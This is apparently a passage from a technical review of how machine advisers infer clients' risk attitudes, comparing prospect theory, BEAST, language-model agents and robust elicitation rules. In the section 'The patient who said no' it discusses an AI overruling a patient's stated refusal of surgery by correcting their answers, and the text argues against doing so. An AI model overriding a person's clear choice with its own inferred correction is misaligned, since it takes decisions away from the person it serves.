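[EV(A) − EV(B)] + [S(A) − S(B)] + e > 0

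Here EV is the average payout, S is the average of the imagined outcomes and e is a random error. The person imagines each outcome in one of four ways: drawing from the stated probabilities, treating all outcomes as equally likely, considering only whether they win or lose, or assuming the worst. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses the standard parameter values, with at most three imagined outcomes per option and the same settings for the whole population.

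In a choice between $42 for sure and an even chance of $100, the lottery's average payout is $8 higher. Suppose that the client first assumes the worst, which puts the lottery $42 behind, then imagines winning, which puts it $58 ahead, and then imagines losing, which puts it $42 behind again. These three differences average about −$8.67. Adding the $8 advantage gives −$0.67, which is so close to zero that the random error determines the choice. If the client had imagined three wins, they would have taken the lottery without hesitation. The model thus produces both the client's price of about $42 and their inconsistent choices near that price.

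BEAST did well in open competitions. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2018 competition in which teams received data on 210 choice problems and predicted how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. The organizers scored each model by how many people's choices one would have to average to predict another person's choices equally well. The winner, a machine learning program that used BEAST's predictions and its psychological components as inputs, scored about 24. A version of BEAST without machine learning came second with 23, and the difference was not statistically significant. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.

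Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with prospect theory on the 48 new problems that had stated probabilities and no feedback on earlier choices, the kind of problem prospect theory was designed for. Even on these, prospect theory predicted only about as well as data from 7 people would, and BEAST about as well as data from 15.

When Peterson and colleagues tested BEAST on their much larger dataset, it predicted choices less accurately than the unrestricted network, which suggested that theory might matter less as data grow. Most later work suggests that theory still helps when data are plentiful. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) combined BEAST with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. On two large datasets, the combination predicted choices more accurately than both neural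 networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices well in experiments not used to train it. Combining theory with machine learning predicts people's average choices better than using either alone.

### A known client or a new one

The ranking changes when the task is to predict one person, as an adviser must. He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022) compared 58 models of risky choice and found that cumulative prospect theory with Prelec's weighting function predicted best. BEAST was not among them, because it needs simulations and is hard to fit. *Beyond analytic bounds* (Agassi and Plonsky, 2024) added BEAST and a more adaptable version of it, and repeated the comparison on 1,565 choice problems from 15 datasets.

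When each model was fitted to 90% of a person's answers and used to predict the rest, prospect theory with Prelec's function stayed in first place. The adaptable version of BEAST came fifth on problems with losses and tenth on problems without them, where the original version also did badly. When the models were used to predict the choices of people whose answers had been left out of the fitting entirely, both versions of BEAST ranked in the top three on problems with losses, with no significant difference from prospect theory.

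The choice of problems also mattered. Many datasets came from experiments with carefully designed questions. In the only two made up entirely of randomly selected problems, the adaptable BEAST beat all 58 other models, even for people it had been fitted to. Like randomly selected problems, portfolios are not designed to bring out a particular effect, so those two datasets may match an adviser's work more closely.

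A program could sensibly start with a model of the average person for each new client and switch to a personal model as the client answers questions. But the evidence for the personal model comes from people who answered between 50 and 150 questions each, and few clients would answer that many.

### Showing choices or stating preferences

A program can also give a client's answers to a language model as text, without fitting a function. Alternatively, the client can skip the questions and describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared these two approaches among 267 adults in the United States.

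Each person first made 13 choices between two lotteries. Two were easy, with one option clearly better. Five were hard, with similar averages or more outcomes, and six tested for violations of expected utility such as the common ratio effect. With their choices still in view, people then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 new choices of the same three types. Two agents, both running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict these new choices, one from the person's first 13 choices and the other from the instructions. The agents' choices could determine a person's bonus, so people had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly.

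| Information about the person | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a fitted expected utility model | 75% |

The agent given the choices did significantly better than the one given the instructions, but the difference was less than half a choice out of 13. An agent given two choices did as well as the one given the instructions if those choices came from the hard questions or from those that tested expected utility. Easy questions helped less because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

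The language model's accuracy of 74% was not significantly different from the 75% achieved by a simple expected utility model with a power utility function and a logit rule. Cumulative prospect theory gave similar results. Its extra parameters brought no clear benefit with 13 answers per person, even though nearly half of the questions were designed to reveal violations of expected utility.

It is harder to say how close 75% is to the best possible accuracy, because Ellis and Huang did not ask anyone the same question twice. If these people would have repeated 80% of their choices when asked again, a perfect model would have matched between 80% and 89% of their choices. In that case, the fitted model achieved between 42% and 67% of the possible improvement over predicting without any information about the person.

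People's own instructions seem to have failed because people found their preferences hard to put into words. They wrote 239 characters on average, while the AI-written instructions were 1,546 characters long, and an agent given those did about as well as one given the choices themselves. People who violated expected utility more often were harder to predict. Each additional violation was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent given people's own instructions and 2.6 points for the agent given their choices.

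The agent based on a person's choices was more accurate for 46% of people, the agent based on their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. An adviser should therefore test both agents on a few held-out choices rather than let the client pick.

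A program that uses both sources also needs a rule for when they conflict. When an agent had both and they implied different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time. GPT-5.4, which otherwise gave similar results, did so 49% of the time. The same client, giving the same answers, could therefore get different decisions depending on which company's model the adviser uses.

The experiment used binary choices, not indifference points, so it doesn't show how well a few certainty equivalents would have predicted the same people's choices. It was also an easier test than predicting what someone does with their savings. The new questions closely resembled the old ones, in some cases using the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large, and participants could see each lottery's average payout.

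### From money lotteries to other tasks

A model can fail on a new task because the people are different or because the options are. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, separated these causes using certainty equivalents from many groups of participants. In most groups, two flexible machine learning methods predicted slightly better than expected utility and cumulative prospect theory when fitted and tested on the same group. The researchers then fitted each method to some groups, used it to predict others, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. This ratio mostly fell between 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, but it reached 6.42 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

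The difference disappeared when all the groups had priced the same lotteries. The flexible methods worked for new people but not for new lotteries. A portfolio is nearly always a new lottery, so a formula, or a hybrid that includes one, should predict portfolio choices better than a purely flexible method.

Theory-based models may lose their advantage when options are described in words instead of numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examines lotteries described this way, where one option might be consistent but never pay an unusually large amount. Such descriptions give no amounts or probabilities to put into v and w. Machine learning models without behavioural theory predicted these choices better than theory-based ones. This matters for machine advisers that talk with clients, because a client who hears that a fund is "steady" may not respond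 as they would to its numbers.

In robotics, the outcomes are often non-monetary. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that moves among pedestrians. Each of the robot's seven actions has a range of possible results, which differ in progress towards the goal, distance from people, collisions and other features. A simulated user compares pairs of actions, and a program infers how much each feature matters to that user.

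The program could assume either expected utility or cumulative prospect theory. When the user followed prospect theory, the program that assumed it chose better actions in new scenes, and its choices kept improving with more comparisons. The error of the program that assumed expected utility stayed higher, probably because it fitted the user's extra weight on rare collisions as a stronger dislike of collisions. When the user followed expected utility, the program that assumed expected utility did better, since it had fewer parameters to estimate.

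This July 2026 study shows that a wrong assumption about risk can distort what a robot infers about values. No humans took part, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real people. A robot also scores higher in the study if it gives rare events the same exaggerated weight as the user does, but the score doesn't measure whether a machine should act on predictions made with that weight.

#### Do different measures of risk agree?

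For a model fitted to lottery choices to predict choices in other tasks, a person who is cautious in one task should also be cautious in others. The low correlations that Yook and Everett found between investor questionnaires cast some doubt on this, as does the gap between money and years of life in Wakker and Deneffe's certainty equivalents.

Noise explains some of the low correlations between measures. McGranaghan and colleagues estimated that half of the variation in valuations is noise. Two measures with that much noise and independent errors would have a correlation of only about 0.5, even if they captured exactly the same attitude. A low correlation alone therefore does not show that a person has different attitudes in different tasks.

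But noise can't be the whole explanation, because a change of question format often shifts people's answers in a consistent direction.

A designer can separate the two causes by giving a group of clients each measure twice. Suppose answers to the same measure correlate at 0.5 between the two occasions. If answers to two different measures also correlate at about 0.5, the measures capture the same attitude and the program can combine them. If they correlate at only 0.1, most of what each one measures is specific to its own task, and a program that will choose portfolios should learn from choices between portfolios.

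## Which parts of the inferred model a machine should follow

A machine can use a decision model to predict what a person will do or to choose on their behalf. A robot reaching for the same cup as a person needs to predict what the person will do, so its model should include the person's mistakes. An adviser that chooses for a client has to decide what counts as a mistake, and then whether to repeat the client's mistakes.

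The model B client from earlier, whose value function is linear, would give up a sure $20 for a 10% chance of $100, because they value that chance at about $25. A machine that copies the client's probability weights takes the lottery. A machine that keeps the value function but uses the stated probability takes the $20, because it values the lottery at $10. Over 100 such choices, the sure amounts add up to $2,000 and the lotteries to $1,000 on average. The lotteries would pay more in total only about one time in 1,000.

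Correcting the weights can also mean treating two clients differently when they make the same choice. The model A client, who follows expected utility, and the model B client would both take a sure $45 over an even chance of $100. The correction doesn't affect the model A client, whose caution comes entirely from the utility function. It raises the lottery's value to $50 for the model B client, so the machine turns down the $45 that the client would have taken.

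### Correcting for weighting and loss aversion

One view is that people make errors when they distort probabilities or weigh losses more heavily than gains. On this view, a machine should infer a person's utilities with a model that accounts for these errors, then use expected utility to choose for that person. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, note that decision analysts traditionally use expected utility for both steps. That can bias both the inferred utilities and the recommendations.

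Their correction for probability equivalents assumes that people take the sure outcome as their reference point. Suppose that the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst has 0 and the sure outcome has u. Winning the lottery is then a gain of 1 − u, and losing it is a loss of u. A person who is indifferent at a chance p of the best outcome has

w⁺(p) · (1 − u) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · u

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. Solving for u gives the corrected utility:

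u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p))

For the weights, they use a formula from Tversky and Kahneman:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The loss aversion factor λ is 2.25.

Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and having an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Under expected utility, the illness has a utility of 0.90. In the corrected formula, w⁺(0.9) is about 0.71 and w⁻(0.1) is about 0.17, so the utility is 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 · 0.17), or about 0.65. If the only available operation has a 75% chance of success, a machine would advise against it using the uncorrected utility but recommend it using the corrected one.

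For certainty equivalents, the correction is simpler if people see every outcome as a gain, because the utility of the sure amount is just w⁺(p). For the client who finds $42 as good as an even chance of $100, this gives u(42) = 0.42, so the correction removes all of the client's apparent caution.

In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two question formats. A follow-up, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), compared five formats. In sessions at least a week apart, 65 economics students answered questions about two states of health. Prospect theory was the most consistent with their answers, but it improved on expected utility only when one of the options was certain.

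This supports McCord and de Neufville's remedy of leaving out the sure option, which would make the correction unnecessary. The machine can ask the person to compare a 35% chance of living with the illness to an adjustable chance r of full health, with death as the other outcome in both. Under expected utility, the illness has a utility of r/0.35 when the person is indifferent, so indifference at 28% gives 0.8. But this may not remove every bias, because Shubatt and Yang found differences between formats without a sure option.

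#### The patient who said no

The patient asked for a 90% chance of success, but the machine's corrected advice is to have an operation with a 75% chance. If the patient understood the question and really is that afraid of dying in surgery, the machine has mistaken a preference for an error and overruled it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't show whether an answer like this reflects a preference or an error.

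A defender of the correction can reply that the machine can't respect all of the patient's answers anyway, because they imply different utilities for the same illness depending on the question format. Using the uncorrected number means trusting one format over the others. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also recommend the correction only when no one can go back to the person to discuss the inconsistency.

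That reply justifies some correction, but not this one, because the formula uses typical values of λ and c, and the person may be far from typical. The table shows how the corrected utility changes if λ is 0.98, the median Chapman and colleagues found in their national US sample.

| Chance of success the patient asks for | Uncorrected utility | Corrected, λ = 2.25 | Corrected, λ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
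| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

With the lower λ, the machine again advises against the operation. The theory behind the correction is also disputed. Harrison and Swarthout, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, conclude that the theory explains their data poorly. A machine that corrects a client's answers should therefore estimate that client's own λ and weights, and should not use population averages to overrule a clear refusal.

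### Respecting attitudes to risk

On another view, caution is part of what the client wants, or at least a reasonable way of pursuing it. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. For two outcomes, with x better than y, the formula is:

REU(x, p; y) = u(y) + r(p) · (u(x) − u(y))

This is the prospect theory formula for two gains, with r in place of w. In Buchak's theory, however, r(p) is how much a chance p of improving on the worse outcome counts for the person, not a misjudged probability. Two people can agree about every probability and utility and still differ in how much they care about securing a decent minimum compared with keeping a chance of something better.

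In a well-known pair of choices, most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility. But someone who cares about the worst possible outcome has a reason to make both, because the sure $1 million rules out ending up with nothing and neither option in the second pair does.

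If r(p) = p^1.25 and utility is linear, the client puts the same price on every chance of $100 as the model A client does, such as $42 for an even chance. A machine that automatically replaces r(p) with p would treat this client as indifferent to risk, although the client may have thought carefully about how much risk to take.

Buchak's argument is less convincing for the model B client, who overpays for small chances of winning. The formula allows weights that produce this behavior, but a wish to secure a good minimum can't explain why someone would give up a sure $20 for a 10% chance of $100.

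#### Proxies and tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), an OpenAI-funded report for the research group Rethink Priorities, is about when an AI agent should adopt its user's attitude to risk. It distinguishes proxies from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy represents the user, for example by arranging meetings in their name, and should take the risks the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to a good result, and its developer can set its attitude to risk or offer a few versions with different attitudes.

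Whether a machine should follow a user's inferred attitude to risk depends partly on why risk matters to them. Suppose an adviser secretly makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure they had enough money, they have lost nothing they value. If they also object to the risk itself, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit.

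For tools, Clatterbuck and colleagues point to the menus of portfolios that investment firms already offer. One from the broker Charles Schwab gives hypothetical results for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks grew to $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one with 80% in stocks grew to $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. A client can choose between these without knowing what a weighting function is. The menu also limits the client's options, because it has no all-stock portfolio.

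A proxy needs limits too. An agent calibrated to an extremely risk-seeking user might spend all the user's savings on Powerball tickets, and a self-driving car might drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to get an anxious passenger to work on time. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers share responsibility for such actions and should exclude unreasonable attitudes to risk, even if the user has them. They don't offer a general test of what is unreasonable, since it depends on the stakes and the setting. A limit is easiest to defend when other people could get hurt, and harder to defend when only the user's own money is at risk, because it is then paternalistic.

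If the user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends assuming the most cautious reasonable one. For example, a driver whose seatbelts are broken can make the passengers wait for a repair without asking them, but should ask before driving without fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule accounts for losses but not for missed gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious has lost a chance at something they value, and treating that as less harmful than a loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

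They are also sceptical of using this reference's other methods to estimate risk attitude, because they think risk parameters fitted to hypothetical lotteries depend too much on the stakes, the probabilities and the context. They prefer observing real decisions or asking people how willing they are to take risks in general. In a survey of about 22,000 people in Germany, Dohmen and colleagues found that answers to this question were fairly reliable and predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs.

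A general answer is too coarse for choosing between two similar portfolios. Ellis and Huang found that 13 lottery choices predicted people's next choices better than their own written instructions did. The general question seems best for placing a new client in a broad category, which more specific choices can then refine.

#### Which attitude to respect

Deferring to a client's attitudes is difficult when those attitudes conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse it once but accept 100 tosses. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is only about 7%. A machine that makes many small decisions for such a client and copies their response to a single toss would refuse all 100. The same problem arises for a client who avoids every risky investment but worries about having too little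 money in retirement.

Someone who favours deference can answer that the machine should follow the client's attitude to the combined result. That works for the coin tosses, but it requires the machine to know which decisions belong together. Even when the machine acts on the client's long-term goals, it also has to predict their short-term reactions, because a client who accepts the aggressive portfolio for its long-run growth may still sell after a 40% loss.

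### Testing which choices are mistakes

Instead of treating all probability weighting as an error or all of it as a preference, a designer could look for evidence about particular choices. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three ways to do this. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. The three tests are:

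- **Understanding:** Can the person correctly state the chances and payments of each option?

- **Confidence:** How confident is the person in their choice, on a scale from 0 to 100?

- **Pattern matching:** Do people show the same pattern in similar tasks without risk, where one answer is objectively wrong?

In the main experiment, 999 people each made 20 choices. In the basic risky task, they chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The chance ranged from 10% to 90%, and the sure amount was always $1 above or below the lottery's average payout. For a 50% chance, the sure amount was $14 or $16. Someone who cared only about the average payout would choose the sure amount half the time. Other tasks divided all the chances of winning by five, to test for the common ratio effect.

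Each risky task also had a version without risk, in which people were offered the payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, an even chance of $30 became 0.5 × $30 for certain. Anyone who chose $14 instead made a mistake, because the other option was worth $15.

The table shows how often people took the sure amount in the basic tasks and how many percentage points less often they took the safer option after the chances shrank. In the tasks without risk, "sure amount" means the payment that needs no calculation.

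| Choices | Took the sure amount | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Described the options correctly | 75% | 15 points |
| Described them incorrectly | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Tasks with risk | 76% | 17 points |
| Tasks without risk | 64% | 14 points |

The tests conflict on whether caution is a mistake. People who understood the options were more cautious, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution. If low confidence indicates a mistake, the mistake is being too bold. But people also favoured the "sure amount" in tasks without risk, where caution makes no sense. This implies that both caution and the common ratio effect are errors.

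#### Why the tests disagree

Bernheim and colleagues ran follow-up experiments with about 3,000 more people to find out what the tests measure. In one, 600 people explained why they weren't fully confident in their choices. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a faulty shortcut, got a top rating for only 22%. Low confidence therefore often means a person knowingly took a risk.

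Pattern matching fails for a different reason. Many people thought the tasks without risk were risky. When they described a fixed payment as a gamble, they took the "sure amount" 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. Otherwise, the figures were 53% and 4 points. In another experiment, 600 people saw clear reminders that these tasks involved no risk. They still got 27% of the tasks wrong in the first half, but their errors no longer looked like caution or a common ratio effect.

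The understanding test is the most reliable, but it misses many wrong choices. In the tasks without risk, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had described both options correctly. Some may have doubted their own arithmetic and avoided the option that required it. The test probably misses more in risky tasks, where there is more to misunderstand.

These results weaken the case for automatically correcting small-stakes caution, because neither of the tests that could have shown it to be a mistake is reliable. They don't prove that the caution is reasonable, since passing a test only means it detected no error. The main experiment also had no losses and no prize above $30, so an adviser can't use it to judge whether loss aversion about retirement savings is a mistake.

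The method leaves most choices undecided, but it can still help a machine that has to act. The machine can discard answers based on a misunderstanding, which neither of the other views gives a reason to keep, and ask the client about the rest. Bernheim and colleagues accept that evidence can't settle every choice. If someone knows all the facts and still prefers sugary drinks to better health, no further fact can prove their goals wrong.

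### What to ask the client

Before recording an answer, the machine can ask the client to restate the chance and payment in each option. This understanding test takes less than a minute. If the client makes a mistake, the machine should explain the options and repeat the question.

Once the machine has a model, it can ask whether the client agrees with it. Most people wouldn't understand a question about g, so the machine should describe a decision instead. For the model B client, it could explain that they seem willing to give up $20 for a 10% chance of $100, and that over 100 such choices this would cost them about $1,000 on average. The client might reply that they enjoy the chance of winning, that they hadn't realized how unlikely it was, or that they would do it once but not 100 times. The machine should act differently in each case, even though the client's original choices were the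 same.

The machine should show the client both a single choice and the total over 100 choices, because the total makes the lottery look worse. Slovic and Tversky found that arguments can change people's minds, so the machine should also present the case for the client's original choice and ask again on another day.

People can explain their decisions to some extent. In the experiment on confidence, Bernheim and colleagues taught participants eight possible reasons for doubt, using examples about a man choosing between two social events. When tested on new examples, 83% correctly identified at least three of four reasons. The researchers think it may be reasonable to set a choice aside if the client reports not having understood the options, but they doubt that people can reliably answer subtler questions about how they decided.

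Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest also asking the user after a bad result. The agent could tell the user that the outcome had a 20% chance and ask whether they still want it to make decisions like that. This reveals more than asking how satisfied they are, since a good decision can turn out badly.

The machine can calculate the best action with the client's own weights and again with the stated probabilities, and ask the client only when the two differ. For an even chance of $100, the model B client's weights give a value of $42 and the stated probability gives $50. Both calculations favour the lottery over a sure amount below $42, and both favour a sure amount above $50, so the machine only needs to ask about offers in between. For a 10% chance of $100, that range runs from $10 to about $25.

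## Acting when the model may be wrong

Even a machine that knows which of the client's attitudes to respect can misjudge how strong they are. Suppose that the client follows model A, but the machine has fitted model B, which gives the same price of $42 for an even chance of $100. The machine can choose one of three lotteries for the client, each with an average payout of $50:

| Lottery | Machine's estimate (model B) | Worth to the client (model A) |
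|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $42 | $42 |
| 10% chance of $500 | $126 | $28 |
| 1% chance of $5,000 | $820 | $16 |

The machine picks the 1% chance of $5,000, the worst of the three for this client. Model B scores the first lottery correctly, but its errors make the other two look better. Choosing the highest-scoring option tends to select one that the model overrates.

Random errors also make the machine overestimate the option it chooses. Suppose all the portfolios are equally good and the machine's estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100. On average, the best-looking of 10 portfolios will seem about $154 better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about $324 better. Similar portfolios have similar errors, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still grows as the machine searches more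 widely.

### Choosing for the worst case

In 2015, Armbruster and Delage proposed that a machine should not settle on a single model. In their approach, preference robust optimization, the machine keeps every utility function in the ambiguity set. For each option z, it finds the lowest expected utility that any of these functions gives, and it picks the option for which this minimum is highest:

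max over z of [ min over u in the set of E(u(z)) ]

Chen and colleagues explain that Hu and Mehrotra made the problem easier to compute by treating the utility function as a cumulative distribution function, which also rises from 0 to 1. A utility of 0.5 for $42 then corresponds to a 50% chance that some random number is at most $42. The client's answers become conditions on averages, and the search for the best option becomes a linear program.

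Suppose the client owns a 10% chance of $100 and someone offers $15 for it. The ambiguity set contains only models A and B. Under model A the lottery is worth $5.60, and under model B it is worth $25.11. Utilities from different models have no common unit, so the machine compares certainty equivalents, as in a version of the rule that *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) describes. The machine sells because the client gets $15 under either model, while the lottery may be worth only $5.60.

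### Minimizing regret

Another rule is based on regret, which is how much worse a decision is for the user than the best decision would be. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the rule for an automated system that knows only that the user's utility function lies in some set. The system finds the largest possible regret of each decision and picks the decision for which it is smallest.

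| Decision | Worst value | Regret under model A | Regret under model B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for $15 | $15.00 | $0 | $10.11 | $10.11 |
| Keep the lottery | $5.60 | $9.40 | $0 | $9.40 |

A machine using this rule keeps the lottery. The two rules disagree because the worst-case rule ignores missed gains. If the offer were only $6, a machine using the worst-case rule would still sell, which would save a model A client 40 cents but cost a model B client $19.11.

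However, the result of the regret rule can depend on the unit. If the machine measures regret in value instead of dollars, where $0 has a value of 0 and $100 has a value of 1, the largest regret is 0.12 for keeping the lottery and 0.10 for selling it, so the machine sells. Dollars are the better unit for an adviser, because the client can understand a possible loss of $10.11 and say whether it matters.

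### Is the worst case too cautious?

Chen and colleagues warn that worst-case choices are often too conservative, as do Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism*. Simulations in the second paper show why this can happen even when the machine has a good estimate. After 50 questions, a function from the centre of the ambiguity set was within 0.06 of the simulated person's true utilities at every amount checked, but the set still allowed utilities that differed by 0.42 at its widest point. A machine that plans for the worst function in the set would ignore most of the accurate information in the central estimate.

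Their remedy is to limit how bad the worst case can be. They describe a utility function by how much it rises between neighbouring amounts and start from the central function. Each rise can differ from its central value by only a share of the full possible range, and these shares must add up to a total that the designer sets. A total of zero leaves only the central function, and the highest total restores the full worst case.

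In the $15 example, the midpoint of the two certainty equivalents is about $15.36 and the worst case is $5.60. A simple version of this limit lets the machine's worst case move only a set share of the way from the midpoint to $5.60. If the offer is $12, the machine keeps the lottery as long as that share is less than about a third. The designer still has to choose the share, which the client's answers don't determine.

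The objection also depends on what the machine measures. Suppose that it knows only that the client's utility function is concave, runs from 0 at $0 to 1 at $100, and has a slope of at most 2 on that scale. It can choose a sure $45 or an even chance of $100:

- The lottery's certainty equivalent could be as low as $25, so a machine that compares worst certainty equivalents takes the $45.

- The utility of $45 could be as low as 0.45, while the lottery's expected utility is always 0.5, so a machine that compares worst expected utilities takes the lottery.

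The second machine ranks options by worst-case expected utility, and before it asks any questions it treats the client as risk-neutral. Chen and colleagues prove that the lowest possible utility curve belongs to the ambiguity set, and at this stage that curve is a straight line. Each option's worst-case expected utility is therefore its average payout on the utility scale. A designer who wants to protect cautious clients should compare certainty equivalents instead.

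### When another question is worth asking

In the $15 example, the machine can avoid both kinds of mistake by asking whether the client would rather have $15 or a 10% chance of $100. A client who fits model A takes the money, and one who fits model B takes the lottery.

How much is the answer worth? Let q be the probability that the client follows model A. Keeping the lottery has an expected loss of 9.40 · q, compared with the best decision for this client, and selling has one of 10.11 · (1 − q). Without asking, the best the machine can do is the smaller of the two. If the client's answer is always right, asking removes the loss completely, so the question is worth

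min(9.40 · q, 10.11 · (1 − q))

With q at 50%, that is $4.70. The value peaks at $4.87 when q is about 52% and falls to about 50 cents when q is 95%.

With the logit rule from earlier (μ = 0.2), a model A client gives the wrong answer about 13% of the time and a model B client about 12%. If q is 50% and the machine follows the answer, the expected loss is about $1.20, so the question is worth about $3.50. A question has value only if some possible answer would change what the machine does, so if q is 95%, a single answer is worth nothing. An unexpected choice of the lottery would lower q only to 74%, and selling would still be the better decision.

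If the same answer helps with n similar decisions, the machine should ask when

n · (expected loss without asking − expected loss after asking) > cost of the question

Each question takes the client's time and patience, which *UCP-Networks* (2013) also counts against asking more. If the answer would help with ten decisions like this one, the question is justified as long as the client's time and effort are worth no more than about $35. An adviser should therefore ask more questions at the beginning, when an answer can improve many later portfolios.

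Without a probability for each model, the machine can use regret to decide when to stop asking questions. *RIGA* (2023) describes systems that ask until the largest regret of the best decision falls below a set tolerance. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) also allows them to stop when questions become too burdensome. The largest regret here is $9.40, which is an upper limit on the total value of further questions about this one sale.

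A machine can often act well while much about the client is still unknown. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two rules for a machine that plans a series of actions. The best procedure combined the regret rule with questions about rewards that could change the current plan. It found a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50 questions, fewer than one per unknown reward. Much uncertainty about the rewards remained, but little of it affected the choice of plan. Proving that the plan was nearly optimal took more questions.

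*Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) objects that these regret methods assume perfect answers. In the $15 example, one mistaken answer would remove the correct model, and the machine would make the wrong decision with a calculated regret of zero. If mistakes are likely, the machine should keep a probability for each model or repeat the question before a large decision.

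### A portfolio test

Chen and colleagues tested how well the answers from Maximum Utility Split guide an adviser's investments. Their adviser averaged the two most extreme functions in the ambiguity set, those with the smallest and largest areas under their curves. The adviser then chose the portfolio with the highest expected utility under that average, instead of using the worst-case rule.

The simulated client had $10,000 to divide among cash and funds that tracked energy companies, technology companies, gold, US government bonds and the dollar. The returns were from 2020 to 2023. The adviser offered 44 questions, and the client answered none, a quarter, half or all of them.

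The table shows how much the portfolio's weekly return typically differed from that of the best portfolio under the client's true utility function. The figures, in percentage points, are square roots of the mean squared errors that Chen and colleagues report.

| Method | No answers | 11 answers | 22 answers | 44 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Utility Split | 2.42 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
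| Random split | 2.42 | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.24 |
| Random split with random prizes | 2.42 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Polyhedral, breakpoint at 0.1 | 2.42 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Polyhedral, breakpoints at 0.25 and 0.75 | 2.42 | 1.73 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

With 11 answers, Maximum Utility Split came closer than any other method with 44. But the set-up may have helped. The utility scale ran up to $100,000, so the client's $10,000 was at 0.1. If this test used the same maximum slope of 10 as the others, the first question in Maximum Utility Split was about exactly that amount, and the second-best method had a breakpoint there too. The simulated client also never made a mistake. Chen and colleagues did not run a worst-case adviser on the same data, so the test doesn't show how much the client would have lost from cautious advice.

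### When the weights are uncertain too

All of these functions belong to expected utility. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) extend the worst-case approach to cumulative prospect theory, where the value function and the weighting functions are uncertain. They calculate how much cash someone would have to add to a risky position to make it acceptable under every model in the set.

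Take an even chance of winning or losing $100, and a client with a linear value function and equal weights for the two outcomes. With an added amount m, the bet is acceptable if

100 + m ≥ λ · (100 − m)

At λ = 2.25, m must be at least about $38. At λ = 0.98, the client would accept the bet even after paying $1 for it. If the machine can't rule out either value, m must be at least about $38 to cover the worst case.

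As with the $42 answer, the weights and values are hard to separate. The method does this with four types of question:

1. Choices between a sure loss and a chance of the largest loss, which compare the value of one loss directly with one weight.

2. The same kind of choice for gains.

3. Choices between nothing and a lottery over the best gain and the worst loss. By bisection, these show how the two sides of the value function compare.

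4. Choices between a sure amount and a lottery with both a gain and a loss. These refine the whole value function, using the weights estimated from the first two types.

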